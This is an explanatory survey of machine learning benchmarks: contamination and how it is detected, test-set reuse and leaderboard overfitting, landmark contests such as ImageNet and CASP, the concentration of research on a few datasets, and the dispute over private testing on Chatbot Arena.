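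The correction also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, and the Pythia models, trained on The Pile, did no better than guessing on MMLU. After it, all three families had similar accuracy for the same computing power. By the researchers' measure, the correction also reduced the apparent progress on MMLU since November 2023 to about a sixth.

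They compare the problem to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The analogy is fair for researchers who want to know which training method is better. Someone choosing a model to use as it is should probably look at the uncorrected score, because they benefit from any training that makes the model better at the task. The correction also requires training each model further, which developers of closed models may not allow, and it would not erase memorised test items.

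### Detection and prevention

The simplest precaution is a canary string, a long random sequence that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can then remove any document containing it from their training data, and outsiders can check whether a model can complete it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canary strings, along with password protection for published test data. A canary string doesn't help when someone pastes a question into a forum without it, or when a developer ignores it.

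Developers can also search their training data for overlap with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. The last two checks matter because a search for matching text can miss paraphrases, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes, and datasets that others have derived from a benchmark. But the comparison leaves out the reference answers, so it could miss a document that contains an answer without resembling the question.

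Outsiders usually can't run such a search because they don't have the training data. Andy Zhang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that most models have no public overlap figures. Even when a search finds a copy, it doesn't show how much the copy raised the model's score. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) flagged 13.8% of 513 MMLU questions as contaminated. In a separate test of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 7 points on average when the questions were worded more indirectly, though indirect questions may also be harder to understand.

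Statistical tests can be used to look for traces in the model instead. If the order of a benchmark's items is arbitrary, a model that was not trained on the file should not tend to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. A tester can compare the probability of the published order with that of 99 random shuffles. Without exposure, the published order would have a 1 in 100 chance of ranking highest. This test rarely gives a false positive, but it requires access to the model's probabilities and misses items that appeared in training singly, reworded or in a different order.

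Other tests check whether a model can produce details it shouldn't have had access to. When asked to list its instructions for a music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) had three leading models guess missing parts of test items. They succeeded much less often on newly written items than on established benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new items correctly, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess is weaker evidence of contamination than a long passage reproduced word for word. Finding no trace of contamination doesn't prove that the test was absent from the training data.

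Keeping the test set hidden prevents most direct exposure. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, but they had to send its questions to companies such as OpenAI to test closed models, so they kept a few problems in reserve in case the rest leaked. Even with a hidden test set, developers can train models on similar tasks or learn from the scores if they can submit many times, and the benchmark can still saturate. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, whereas outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because its tasks were public.

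The remaining defence is to use items that did not exist when the model was trained. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), all nine models scored lower on puzzles posted after the cutoff date than on those from 2020 or earlier, by between 6 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 for Grok 4.7. The older puzzles may have been in the training data, or the recent ones may be harder in ways that affect weaker models more. The dates alone are not enough to tell which. Before the cutoff, scores did not fall steadily as puzzles got newer, though one might expect them to if older puzzles had simply had more time to spread.

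A dated test is also protected only from models trained before its date. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) therefore builds new private tests from six-month batches of recent research papers, using tasks such as putting fragments of text in order or filling in gaps. These tests are easy to renew, but they measure something narrower than the ability to solve a research problem. Even a puzzle posted last week may be an old one with different names.

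## What the field gains from benchmarks

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, trucks and ships. More than 15,000 papers report results on it, and most of the teams behind them tested many more models than they reported. Machine learning researchers put the test images on the internet, although statisticians would have advised keeping them secret.

Moritz Hardt, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, makes the scientific case for benchmarks in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an essay for the institute he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He grants the usual complaints, including that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming and rely on exploited annotators. But he argues that if AI has progressed, benchmarks must in some sense have worked, because researchers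 made most of that progress by competing on them.

That argument doesn't show that the field would have progressed more slowly without benchmarks, since nobody can run the comparison. Hardt makes a more specific claim that is easier to test. He thinks a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking of models, because rankings often hold on new data when scores do not, as the rebuilt ImageNet test set showed. A reliable ranking lets thousands of teams build on the same improvements without talking to each other, though it doesn't explain why one design beats another.

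### Why reuse should ruin a test set

When a team sees its score, adjusts its model and submits again, the model comes to depend on the test data, even if the team never sees a test answer. As Hardt explained in *The reusable holdout* (2015), the team's public score can then keep rising while its model gets no better.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how bad this can get. Suppose a competition has 4,000 yes-or-no test items and reports the exact score of every submission. A competitor submits 1,000 lists of random answers. About half score above 50% by luck, with an average margin of about 0.6 percentage points. The competitor keeps those lists and takes a majority vote on each item. Each kept list matches the test answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The combined list would score about 61% on the test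 but only 50% on new items.

If researchers fix k models in advance and test them on n items, the largest error in any of the scores grows only as √(log k / n). If they can choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n). The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's remedy, limits the error to about (log k / n)^(1/3). For a test of 10,000 items, and ignoring constants, these expressions give:

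| Models tested | Fixed in advance | Chosen using earlier scores, with the Ladder | Chosen using earlier scores, all scores reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 points | 7.7 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 8.8 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 100 |

The table omits constants, so it shows how fast the errors grow and not their actual size. The last column is a worst case that assumes someone is trying to exploit the scores.

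### Two ways to protect a test set

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), by Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and four colleagues, describes Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls a researcher's access to the test set. When the researcher asks for a score, the algorithm calculates it on both the training data and the test data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test items. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the test score with some random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times, after which it stops returning scores.

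The idea comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics without revealing any individual's data. Here the test items take the place of the individuals. If no answer depends much on any single item, a researcher can't easily fit a model to the items. The number of safe uses grows roughly as the square of the number of items, so doubling the test set allows about four times as many.

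The Ladder is a simpler method that publishes a team's new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The random-answer attack then fails, because almost every list gets the same reply and the attacker can't tell which ones were lucky. The proof relies on the team learning little from its scores. With a margin of one point, a team's published error can fall only about 100 times from 100% to zero, however many models it submits, so its feedback is just a short record of when it improved and by how much.

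Blum and Hardt also reran a photo-quality competition from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, with a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin. The ranking of the 1,785 submissions barely changed, and only two submissions in the final top ten swapped places. The Ladder therefore did little harm to honest competitors, but the competition had almost no overfitting for it to prevent.

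A competitor can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts, since each account has its own previous best. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An open benchmark is even easier to exploit, because anyone with the answers can calculate every score privately.

### What happened in 120 competitions

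Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, checked how much overfitting occurred in 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public and a private part. Competitors see their public scores throughout the contest, but the private scores decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. If competitors overfit, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

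The two scores usually agreed closely. In the 34 contests that used ordinary accuracy, the average gap was mostly within two points and favoured each part about equally often. Five contests had larger gaps, but all five had obvious defects. In one, the organisers had not split the data randomly. Another had a public test set of 90 items, and a third had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test items as a reasonable minimum.

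They did find signs of mild overfitting. In one of the four largest contests, the top tenth of submissions scored about one point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. A stricter statistical test also showed more large gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, though similar models and very large test sets make that result hard to interpret.

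This is strong evidence that ordinary competition does much less damage than the worst case allows, but weaker evidence about open benchmarks. Kaggle's competitors know that the hidden part decides the prize, which gives them a reason not to chase the public score that a researcher who wants a record on CIFAR-10 doesn't have. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit. Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reuse make results more reliable, but evidence from contests that already had such limits can't settle that.

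### Why so little overfitting

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which can all be partly true. Blum and Hardt suggest that people unintentionally behave like the Ladder. A team that looks only for clear improvements on its best result learns about as little from the test set as it would if the Ladder reported its scores.

Another explanation is that the models are alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and measured how often both were right or both were wrong about an image. They matched on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Testing a model that makes nearly the same mistakes as the last one is close to repeating the same test, so there are fewer chances for a model to score well by luck.

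Mania and colleagues calculated how many more models a test set can reliably evaluate when the models are similar. With 50,000 images, researchers could test 257,397 models fixed in advance and have a 95% probability that every score is within one point of its true value. Taking similarity into account raised that number about fourfold. This gain is modest, and most of the calculation assumes that nobody used earlier scores to choose later models. With a further assumption about how the models' predictions are related, the gain grows to several orders of magnitude.

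The number of possible answers also matters. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but only once in a thousand on ImageNet, so random submissions reveal much less about the answers. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved that with m classes the worst-case error is roughly √m times smaller for moderate numbers of submissions. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, that factor is about 32, before a correction that reduces it. The number of classes can't explain why Kaggle's yes-or-no contests also held up.

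The puzzle has therefore led to a good deal of theory. These bounds hold for any test set, so they would meet the Alignment Journal's deletion criterion, but few people would have needed them if researchers had used each test set once. More theory came from work on ImageNot, the dataset with unchecked labels that Salaudeen and Hardt made as unlike ImageNet as they could. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, its researchers proved that when annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label per item is best for ranking. They also proved that "dynamic" benchmarks, whose makers keep adding items that current models get wrong, can stop producing progress after a few rounds.

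### AlexNet and the ImageNet challenge

The best-known discovery made through a benchmark came from the 2012 ImageNet challenge. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a large convolutional network, now called AlexNet. Most other entrants used image features that people had designed by hand. These are the winning top-5 errors, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for the last two rows, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

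| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and the University of Illinois | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

Trained on the same data as its rivals, AlexNet had an error of 16.4%, which was 9.8 points lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The best result had improved by only 2.4 points the year before. The 15.3% that people often quote is for a version that also trained on extra images.

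Other researchers changed their methods almost at once. In 2013 most entrants used deep convolutional networks, and in 2014 nearly all did. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when there was little left to improve.

A shared test mattered because experts had been confident that neural networks were the wrong approach to computer vision. In a prologue to a reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the AlexNet team recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Reviewers could reasonably hold that opinion about one paper, but it was much harder to hold after a neural network had beaten every carefully designed system on the same images. The episode is probably the best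 argument against requiring insight from every paper, since the reviewers' idea of insight depended on a view of vision that turned out to be mistaken.

The shared test also helped researchers decide which parts of AlexNet to keep. The team reported that response normalisation, a way of scaling the signals inside the network, reduced its top-1 error by 1.4 points, and that randomly altering the colours of training images reduced it by more than one point. Removing any of the five convolutional layers made the network worse. Dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training, roughly doubled the training needed but prevented substantial overfitting. Clarifai's winning entry used dropout the next year. Researchers later stopped using response normalisation. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, whose network VGG came second in 2014, found that it didn't improve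 their ImageNet results and left it out of most of their models.

The test deserves only part of the credit. Training AlexNet, which had 60 million adjustable parameters, also required ImageNet's 1.2 million labelled training images and fast graphics cards. Neural networks were already doing well in speech recognition, so they would probably have reached computer vision anyway, though perhaps some years later.

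### AlphaFold and the protein contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In 1994 the biologist John Moult and his colleagues started CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a contest to predict proteins' shapes from their amino acid sequences.

Every two years, the CASP organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have found, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive the sequences and submit predicted structures, which independent assessors compare with the experimental ones. Teams can't have trained on the unpublished structures, and each round uses new proteins, so CASP avoids most of the problems of contamination and reuse. But it depends on a steady supply of new experiments, which few benchmarks have.

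The main metric is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and measure what percentage of the amino acids fall within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so it ranges from 0 to 100.

According to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, the best team's median score on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40 or below from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version reached 87 in 2020. Its median score across all proteins that year was 92.4, and Moult regarded about 90 as comparable to experiment. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, 2021) reported a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

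Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the award the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research. The contest made the result believable. Biologists didn't have to trust DeepMind's own tests, because the assessors had structures that the company had never seen.

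AlphaFold mainly predicts a protein's final shape and doesn't explain how the chain folds into it, so if insight means explanation, it supplied less insight than its fame suggests. Biologists still gained predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, which they can use to form and test explanations. Progress was also slow in the decade before 2018, which shows that a good contest doesn't produce discoveries by itself. AlexNet and AlphaFold were chosen with hindsight, and contests that led nowhere are rarely discussed.

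### When data work earns little credit

DeepMind trained the 2020 version of AlphaFold on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters have been adding to since 1971. Few people outside biology could name anyone who built the archive. Most machine learning projects have no such archive, so someone has to collect the data, and that person usually gets less recognition than the person who trains the model.

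Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences in *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, a title that quotes one of their interviewees. They interviewed 53 practitioners building AI for areas such as health, farming, lending and conservation, with 23 working in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa.

The researchers looked for data cascades, in which an early problem with data causes a series of later ones. For example, one practitioner said that even a drop of oil or water could affect the data for a cancer-prediction model. In the study, 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. Many cascades were avoidable, but the damage often appeared only after a system was in use, when it was expensive to repair.

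The 92% is a share of practitioners, not projects, and the researchers deliberately chose people working in difficult settings. The figure also doesn't show that lack of credit caused all the trouble. The most common cause, which affected 55% of the practitioners, was the difference between tidy training data and the physical world. Conflicting rewards affected 32%. In some of those cases, health workers or other field staff had to collect data on top of their normal jobs, with little pay or explanation.

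Later evidence suggests that credit does change what researchers do. After NeurIPS gave datasets and benchmarks their own track, submissions to it roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2024. But credit alone doesn't guarantee better data, because data work is difficult as well as undervalued. Engineers reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and many were still flawed.

### Rankings of language models

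Hardt's claim about rankings rests mostly on ImageNet, where every model did the same task and the main designs were trained on the same images. Language models are trained on different text, which can distort a ranking even on a single task. Their benchmarks also often combine dozens of tasks, so the ranking depends on how the organisers add up the results.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Extra models can change the order of the leaders when a benchmark averages ranks, and one of their examples shows that the same can happen when it counts head-to-head wins. Three models, here called A, B and C, take nine tasks, and then someone adds a fourth, D:

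| Number of tasks | Order before, best first | Order after adding D |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Before D is added, A and B tie with 10 wins each, and C has 7. Adding D puts B ahead of A, 19 wins to 16, even though the order of A, B and C stays the same on every task. B gains more because it beats D on all nine tasks, while A beats D on only six.

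A cleverer way of counting can't remove the problem entirely. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions, and Zhang and Hardt restate the theorem for benchmarks. With at least three tasks and three models, and any pattern of results possible, a benchmark can't guarantee all of the following:

- No single task dictates the result.
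- A model that wins on every task ranks higher.
- The order of two models doesn't depend on which other models take part.

Averaging the scores avoids Arrow's theorem but has a similar weakness. Suppose model A scores 90% and 60% on two tasks and model B scores 80% and 68%, so A has the higher average, 75 to 74. If the first task has yes-or-no answers and someone replaces half of its labels with random ones, A's expected score on it falls to 70% and B's to 65%. A is still better at that task, but B now has the higher average, 66.5 to 65. The ranking by average depends on how far apart the models' scores are on each task, which may have little to do with the task's importance.

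Zhang and Hardt measured diversity and sensitivity to irrelevant changes in 18 benchmarks. They scored diversity from 0, when all the tasks rank the models identically, to 1, when the rankings are unrelated. To measure sensitivity, they searched for the irrelevant change that most disturbed the final ranking. More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive, with a correlation of 0.96 for those that average scores and 0.61 for those that use rankings. SuperGLUE, a set of eight similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.13, and the worst change moved one of its 28 models by 9 places. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, had a diversity of 0.82, and the worst change moved one of its 100 models by about 85 places.

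These are worst cases, and the search could randomise up to 99% of a task's labels. When it had to leave at least half of each task's labels intact, the largest move on the Open LLM Leaderboard was still about 45 places. ImageNet was very stable by the same measure, even after Zhang and Hardt split its classes into 20 tasks, because a model that is good at one group of classes is usually good at the others.

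Benchmarks for AI agents also vary in how well a few of their tasks can reproduce the full ranking of systems. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) tested this with 16 systems on 52 benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.99 for WideSearch but 0.75 for CyberGym. The researchers chose the tasks after seeing the results, so the correlations are higher than they would be for tasks chosen in advance. Still, when a few tasks are enough, a benchmark probably measures something close to a single ability, which makes its ranking easier to interpret.

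Hardt's claim therefore holds best for models with comparable training, tested on one task or several similar ones. A ranking across unrelated tasks reflects the organisers' view of what matters as well as the models' abilities. A hospital and a software company may need different rankings, and they can make their own if the organisers publish results for each task.

Even rankings on a single task need someone who can tell which answers are right. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, developers increasingly use other models as judges, but these tend to favour their own answers. Statistical methods can correct for this bias with a small number of human labels. Hardt reports that when the model being evaluated is at least as good as the judge, even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

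## What research centred on benchmarks costs the field

Competing on shared tests has helped the field progress, but it also has drawbacks. These come from two separate practices, though critics often blame benchmarks for all of them. The first practice is publishing new benchmarks and datasets. The second is rewarding method papers for high scores on existing benchmarks, which reviewers could keep doing even if nobody published a new one. The two need different remedies, because a rule about benchmark papers directly affects only the first.

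### A few datasets get most of the use

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers rely on the same few datasets. Their data came from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers and Facebook's software recorded which papers used which datasets. The main analysis covered 26,691 papers on 133 tasks.

For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

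G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄).

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, n is the number of datasets, and x̄ is the average number of uses. The result is 0 if every dataset gets equal use and close to 1 if one dataset gets nearly all the use. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. If researchers on some task used four datasets 70, 10, 10 and 10 times, the corrected coefficient would be 0.60, which was the median for all tasks in 2020. Incomes in South Africa, the most unequal country on the World Bank's list, had a coefficient of 0.63.

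After allowing for each task's size and age, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in language processing, and its direction there differed between some versions of the analysis.

In a related analysis of 43,140 dataset uses, twelve institutions had produced the datasets behind more than half. In AIhub's interview *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022), Bernard Koch said that there were about 400 institutions in all and that the leading ones mostly owed their share to one or two popular datasets. The concentration among institutions therefore largely reflects the concentration of use on a few datasets.

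Researchers also borrow data from other tasks. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used datasets made for image generation. Most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, but they used the borrowed ones more. Koch attributes this partly to authors needing a widely recognised dataset for other researchers to take their paper seriously, even if they know of a more suitable one.

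If a popular dataset is unrepresentative, all the work that relies on it has the same flaw. Face recognition researchers mostly used eight datasets, many with serious racial and gender biases, while police forces were adopting the technology.

Koch and colleagues accept that some concentration on a few datasets is healthy. A community has to work with a benchmark for a while to learn whether it is valid, and few organisations can collect data such as logs from self-driving cars. Koch also stressed that the study measured the risk of distorted progress and did not show that distortion had occurred. One feared distortion, overfitting through reuse, has turned out to be mild on ImageNet and Kaggle. But that evidence doesn't address the problem of datasets that leave out some groups of people, because a model can do equally well on new photographs of the same kind and still fail on the people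 left out.

The Gini coefficient can also rise when researchers haven't abandoned any datasets. Suppose they use five datasets 20 times each, so the coefficient is 0. If they then make five more and use each once, the corrected coefficient rises to 0.50. A rise can therefore mean that researchers are abandoning datasets, or that they are making new ones that hardly anyone adopts. The coefficient alone cannot establish the "increasing concentration on fewer and fewer datasets" that Koch and colleagues describe. They say that the trend largely holds with other measures, but their own finding about neglected new datasets fits the second explanation at least as well.

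Research on language models is probably less concentrated on a few benchmarks now. Vanschoren, in *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, suggests that language model benchmarks may be an exception because they saturate so quickly. In robotics, concentration is still easy to find. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) found 79 new papers reporting results on one benchmark, LIBERO, in March 2026 alone, a seventh of all the papers with LIBERO results it had found by late May.

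Publishing fewer benchmark papers would not solve this problem, since researchers would have fewer alternatives to the popular datasets. Koch and colleagues praise the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track but doubt that making more datasets is enough, and they want poorer institutions to receive funding to make good ones. Koch would also like authors to explain why their dataset suits the task, a requirement that would mainly affect method papers and take almost no effort to meet.

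### Fewer kinds of research

Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that researchers largely stopped trying many different approaches on the few datasets they rely on. If so, their reliance on those datasets matters more.

In most sciences, researchers judge a claim slowly. They review it, cite it or ignore it, and weigh its accuracy against its simplicity, cost and explanatory power. Koch and Peterson call this organic evaluation. Formal evaluation, as in a clinical trial, uses one or a few measures fixed in advance and gives a clear answer quickly.

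The leading researchers in early AI disagreed about whether intelligence was a matter of logic, symbols or brain-like networks, and had no agreed way to settle the question. Benchmarks could settle at least some disputes. In DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, a statistical model from BBN Technologies narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The next year five more teams took part, and the statistical approach won decisively.

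According to Koch and Peterson, the same efficiency later narrowed the field. If a paper needs a record score, the safest plan is a small change to the current best model. Larger networks and more data reliably raised scores, so researchers kept enlarging their networks. The technology companies that could pay for this gained influence over what everyone studied. Researchers also made less use of other ways to judge a method. Many papers used to include a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so favours methods that learn from little data. Tables that show only accuracy have largely replaced these curves.

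Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people and searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for keywords about five approaches to AI. Papers on deep learning multiplied after 2013, while papers on the other approaches held roughly steady in number, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

These counts show that the field narrowed, but not that benchmarks caused it. Koch and Peterson say that deep learning also benefited from fast graphics cards, large datasets and rich companies. Researchers might have dropped the older methods under any system that valued accuracy. A later version of the argument, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, instead describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarks reward the accuracy at which deep learning excels, while its opaque models are hard to judge in any other way.

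Koch and Peterson also make a good case for monoculture. They think nobody can say whether it is better or worse than basic science at producing knowledge. In their view, its best defence is that work on commercial tasks has brought the field closer to general AI, which decades of free exploration had failed to do.

A newer version of the complaint is about ideas whose use nobody can foresee. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the LSTM, a network for processing sequences. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997, and it gathered citations slowly while researchers preferred support vector machines. Years later it powered voice assistants. Another example is the 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce images that a second cannot tell from real ones. The paper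 did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference.

These examples are weak support for the argument, because both ideas survived and the conference accepted the 2014 paper. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that benchmarks eliminated. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential. This is a fair reason to protect some unfashionable research, but it gives a conference no way to decide how much. Benchmarks can also revive interest in unfashionable ideas, as the ImageNet contest did for neural networks.

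One proposal is to score submissions under several sets of rules, such as one that favours novelty and one that favours benchmark performance, and accept the best papers from each. Simply preferring theory might narrow the field in a different way. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) objects to judging papers by either small leaderboard gains or intricate theorems about idealised settings.

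### Reviewers who want a better model

Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, describes how this preference affects his group's papers, which often show that a well-known neural network fails at something or recognises objects differently from people. He says editors do not dispute the findings but reject the papers for not solving the problem they reveal.

A reviewer for the machine learning conference ICML kept a negative recommendation because the paper offered no way to overcome the failure it described. A reviewer for ICLR, another conference, asked for ways to make networks rely more on shape. A NeurIPS reviewer complained that a paper did not suggest a model "closer to human behavior", and the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* asked for a model that would simulate the human results.

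Bowers replies that a paper can refute a published conclusion without supplying a better model or proving that every possible network would fail. He is right about the logic, since good evidence that a network doesn't see as people do is enough to refute the claim that it does. Bowers accepts that the claim must be important and the refutation convincing.

His evidence is weaker than his argument because it consists of review extracts that a rejected author chose. The ICML editor had written that a solution was "not necessary for acceptance" and asked for a more thorough investigation. *PLOS Computational Biology* is not a machine learning venue, so leaderboards alone probably don't explain the demand for a working model. Still, the reviews are consistent with a field that values building things over finding their flaws. Clearer reviewing instructions would help. The NeurIPS Evaluations and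 Datasets track now welcomes well-supported negative results, but a paper about how networks differ from people may not belong there.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The organisers turn the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time.

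Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model and published only the best result. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. They found none from academic laboratories.

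The highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose a company enters 27 copies of the same model, and each score has a 95% margin of error of 20 points, or a standard error of about 10. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high. In a small test of this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their own model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

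Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can choose between two scores will choose the higher one even if they differ only by chance.

Arena's stronger reply is that the effect is small, because people keep voting after a model's release and the new votes reduce the effect of luck. By Arena's calculation, 50 private tests would add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, enough to raise an even chance of winning to about 52%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* suggests a much larger effect, but it gives inconsistent figures: about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena also objects that the 100-point figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose how much the versions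 varied. Arena is probably right that luck alone adds little to the score of a model with many new votes.

Companies can also use private tests to find a version that really is better, which Arena considers a benefit. That view is reasonable if customers get that version, but Singh and colleagues say nothing guarantees they will.

The two sides also dispute who had access to testing. Singh and colleagues call the testing policy undisclosed. Arena says it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may test as many versions as Arena's systems can handle, and that it tested nine versions for Cohere in early 2025. Many of the study's authors work at Cohere, which makes competing models, as the study acknowledges.

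Companies that take part also receive users' prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9%, close to the 38.6% that those two groups received together. The disagreement is over whether the division is fair. Arena says it shows the best models more often because this improves the service for users.

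Singh and colleagues tested how much Arena data helps by training a model on varying amounts of it. When the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena points out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that training on Arena prompts helps with similar prompts, but not how far it would move a model up the public ranking.

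Arena promised to label some scores provisional when the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had come in. It also promised to mark retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. But Arena's plans did not include the researchers' first recommendation, to publish every private score permanently. Without those scores, readers cannot tell how many versions a developer tested to get its ranking.

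This happens because a high rank is valuable and the rules let companies hide their other attempts. Rejecting benchmark papers would not change either of these. It might have kept this evidence out of print, since *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which NeurIPS accepted, is a paper about a benchmark.

### More benchmarks than anyone maintains

The number of benchmark papers is hard to establish. *QuitoBench* (2026) counts papers whose titles contain terms such as "benchmark" or "dataset for". The title "ImageNet: A Large-Scale Hierarchical Image Database" contains none of the search terms, though *QuitoBench* mentions it as one that makes the paper's purpose plain.

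Counts for single areas are easier to check, and they show different trends. Figures in *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) imply that its survey found 204 programming benchmarks from 2024 and 315 from 2025, a rise of 54%. In AI safety, according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), the number of new benchmarks rose by 307% in 2023, then fell by 18% in 2024 and more steeply in 2025. An incomplete catalogue may explain part of the 2025 fall.

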